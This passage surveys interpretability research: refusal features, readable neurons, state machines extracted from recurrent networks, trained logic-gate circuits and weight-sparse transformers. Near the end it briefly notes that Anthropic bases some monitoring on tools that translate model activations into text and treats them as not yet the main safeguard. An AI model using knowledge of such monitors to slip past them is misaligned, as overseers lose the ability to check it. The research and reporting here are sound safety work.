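Interventions can test these features too. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Using a related kind of learned dictionary, they traced the drop to a refusal feature that kept the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy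 to 93%. The recovery shows that the feature matters, but it's weaker evidence that the feature acts through attention, because reducing a tendency to refuse might restore correct answers in several ways.

### Back to single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the dictionary may be unnecessary. Cammarata blamed the confusing neurons in early image networks mostly on poor architecture and weak tools, not superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested a related claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

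They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, which is simple to rule out for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

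*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

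*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so it still helps to specify in advance which feature to detect.

Larger networks may have too many neurons to read, even if each one is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per piece of text to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore get longer as models grow, even with a short description for each neuron.

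### From recurrent network to state machine

Someone who knows what the nodes represent must still work out the rules that connect them. For a recurrent network with discrete inputs, one can try to extract a finite state machine, the kind of diagram that Hintze and colleagues suggested for Markov Brains.

A network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit shows how this works. It needs to remember only whether to carry a 1, so after training its hidden activations should gather around two points, however many nodes it has. Grouping nearby activations gives two states, and recording what follows each combination of state and input gives a table with eight rows. With $a$ and $b$ for the digits and $c$ for the carry, the table reduces to

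$$\text{output} = a \oplus b \oplus c, \qquad c' = (a \land b) \lor (c \land (a \lor b))$$

*Opening the AI black box* (2024) automated this method. Its program trains a recurrent network, encodes the hidden states as integers or bits, searches for formulas that fit the resulting tables, and writes these formulas as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, then a leading language model, had failed.

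As with Markov Brains, the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable. A network that stores 30 independent bits has about a billion states, and a network with continuous inputs may have no finite table.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents small networks that are already difficult to read in this way. One receives ten real numbers in sequence and must report the position of the second largest. It has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, as many as the perfect block-catcher has nodes in total, and it is right 95.3% of the time.

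Researchers at Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, worked out parts of it from the weights. Two of the neurons, here called $u$ and $v$, follow approximately

$$u' = \text{ReLU}(u+v), \qquad v' = \text{ReLU}(x-u-v)$$

where $x$ is the newest number. Both start at 0. If the inputs are 3, 1 and 5, $u$ takes the values 0, 3 and 3, and $v$ takes the values 3, 0 and 2. Their sum is 3, 3 and 5, the largest number so far. The pair is a continuous counterpart of the latch in the block-catcher, and its rule is just as easy to state once someone has found it.

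Such findings don't yet explain the whole network by Hilton's standard, which is to derive its accuracy from the weights without running it on examples. For a network with 10 weights that picks the smaller of two numbers, the researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured one. They believe they more or less understand one with 32 weights. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough if a derivation for the 432-weight network were as efficient as testing it on random examples. This standard is stricter than the one usually applied to block-catchers, whose accuracy anyone can find by running all 80 trials, but the results show that even a small network can be hard to explain this way.

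### Training a circuit of gates

Another route is to make the network out of logic gates from the start, as in a Markov Brain, but train it by gradient descent. An ordinary gate jumps between 0 and 1, so small changes in it give gradient descent nothing to follow. Felix Petersen and colleagues got around this in 2022 by giving gates smooth versions:

| Gate | Smooth version |
|---|---|
| $a$ AND $b$ | $ab$ |
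| $a$ OR $b$ | $a + b - ab$ |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | $a + b - 2ab$ |

These give the usual results when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. During training, each node outputs a weighted average of all 16 possible two-input gates, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Afterwards, each node keeps only its most heavily weighted gate. The wiring between nodes is random and stays fixed.

The result is an exact circuit, so its logic doesn't have to be inferred from recordings. On handwritten digits, a circuit of 48,000 gates reached about 97.7% accuracy and one of 384,000 gates about 98.5%, close to ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a 2024 version with 61 million gates reached 86.3%, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. But nobody can follow 384,000 gates by eye, and finding a smaller equivalent circuit poses the same difficulties as Boolean minimisation for Markov Brains.

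Weighted sums aren't inherently harder to read than gates. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show how to convert essentially any circuit into a ReLU network with about as many neurons as the circuit has gates and roughly the same shape. XOR, for example, becomes

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

A network built this way would be as readable as its circuit. Ordinary gradient training doesn't favor such networks, because it rewards only correct outputs.

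### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections to encourage readable structure. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks.

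They then isolated the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. A program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well with every other node frozen at its average activation. Using the average avoids some of the problems with knockouts that force a node to 0. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense transformers. Disabling only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

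The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron turns on for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which closing mark the network predicts.

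In another case, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict mistakes. The network detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text to determine whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. Two brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02. A long enough nested list should therefore make the network close too few brackets, and it did. Dense transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting behaviour in unusual conditions is a demanding test, and the block-catcher's formulas have not yet been tested this way.

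These results also bear on why evolved recurrent networks smear their features more than Markov Brains do. Gao and colleagues trained all their networks with gradient descent but varied how densely they were connected, and the sparser networks had smaller, less tangled circuits. This is evidence that dense wiring contributes to smearing, at least in transformers.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing them for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The main parts of the bracket circuit still have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out most of them. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions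 of non-zero weights. They think networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

To study dense networks anyway, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to predict the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

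### Which steps carry over

Interventions carry over best to larger networks. Changing an activation takes one more run of the network, whatever its size, and the result can contradict an explanation that fits every recording. Comparisons with random networks carry over for the same reason. R can only be estimated, as the difference between imperfect probes. Copies of a network saved during training are a rough counterpart to the line of descent, although gradient descent changes nearly all the weights between copies, while a mutation changes only part of a genome.

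A language model's behavior can't be recorded completely, because no list of texts covers everything it might receive. A neuron that has no effect in a million texts might matter in the next one. Without complete recordings, exhaustive searches or full truth tables, an investigator can rarely show that an explanation has left nothing out.

Some of the teams best placed to explain a large network completely have changed their goals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic bases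 some of its monitoring on them, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Others still want the full explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which comes from the work on weight-sparse transformers, argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. Hilton also favours full understanding but thinks the field has spent too little effort on small networks. He thinks networks with a few hundred weights will probably have to become easy to understand before researchers can fully understand one with billions.
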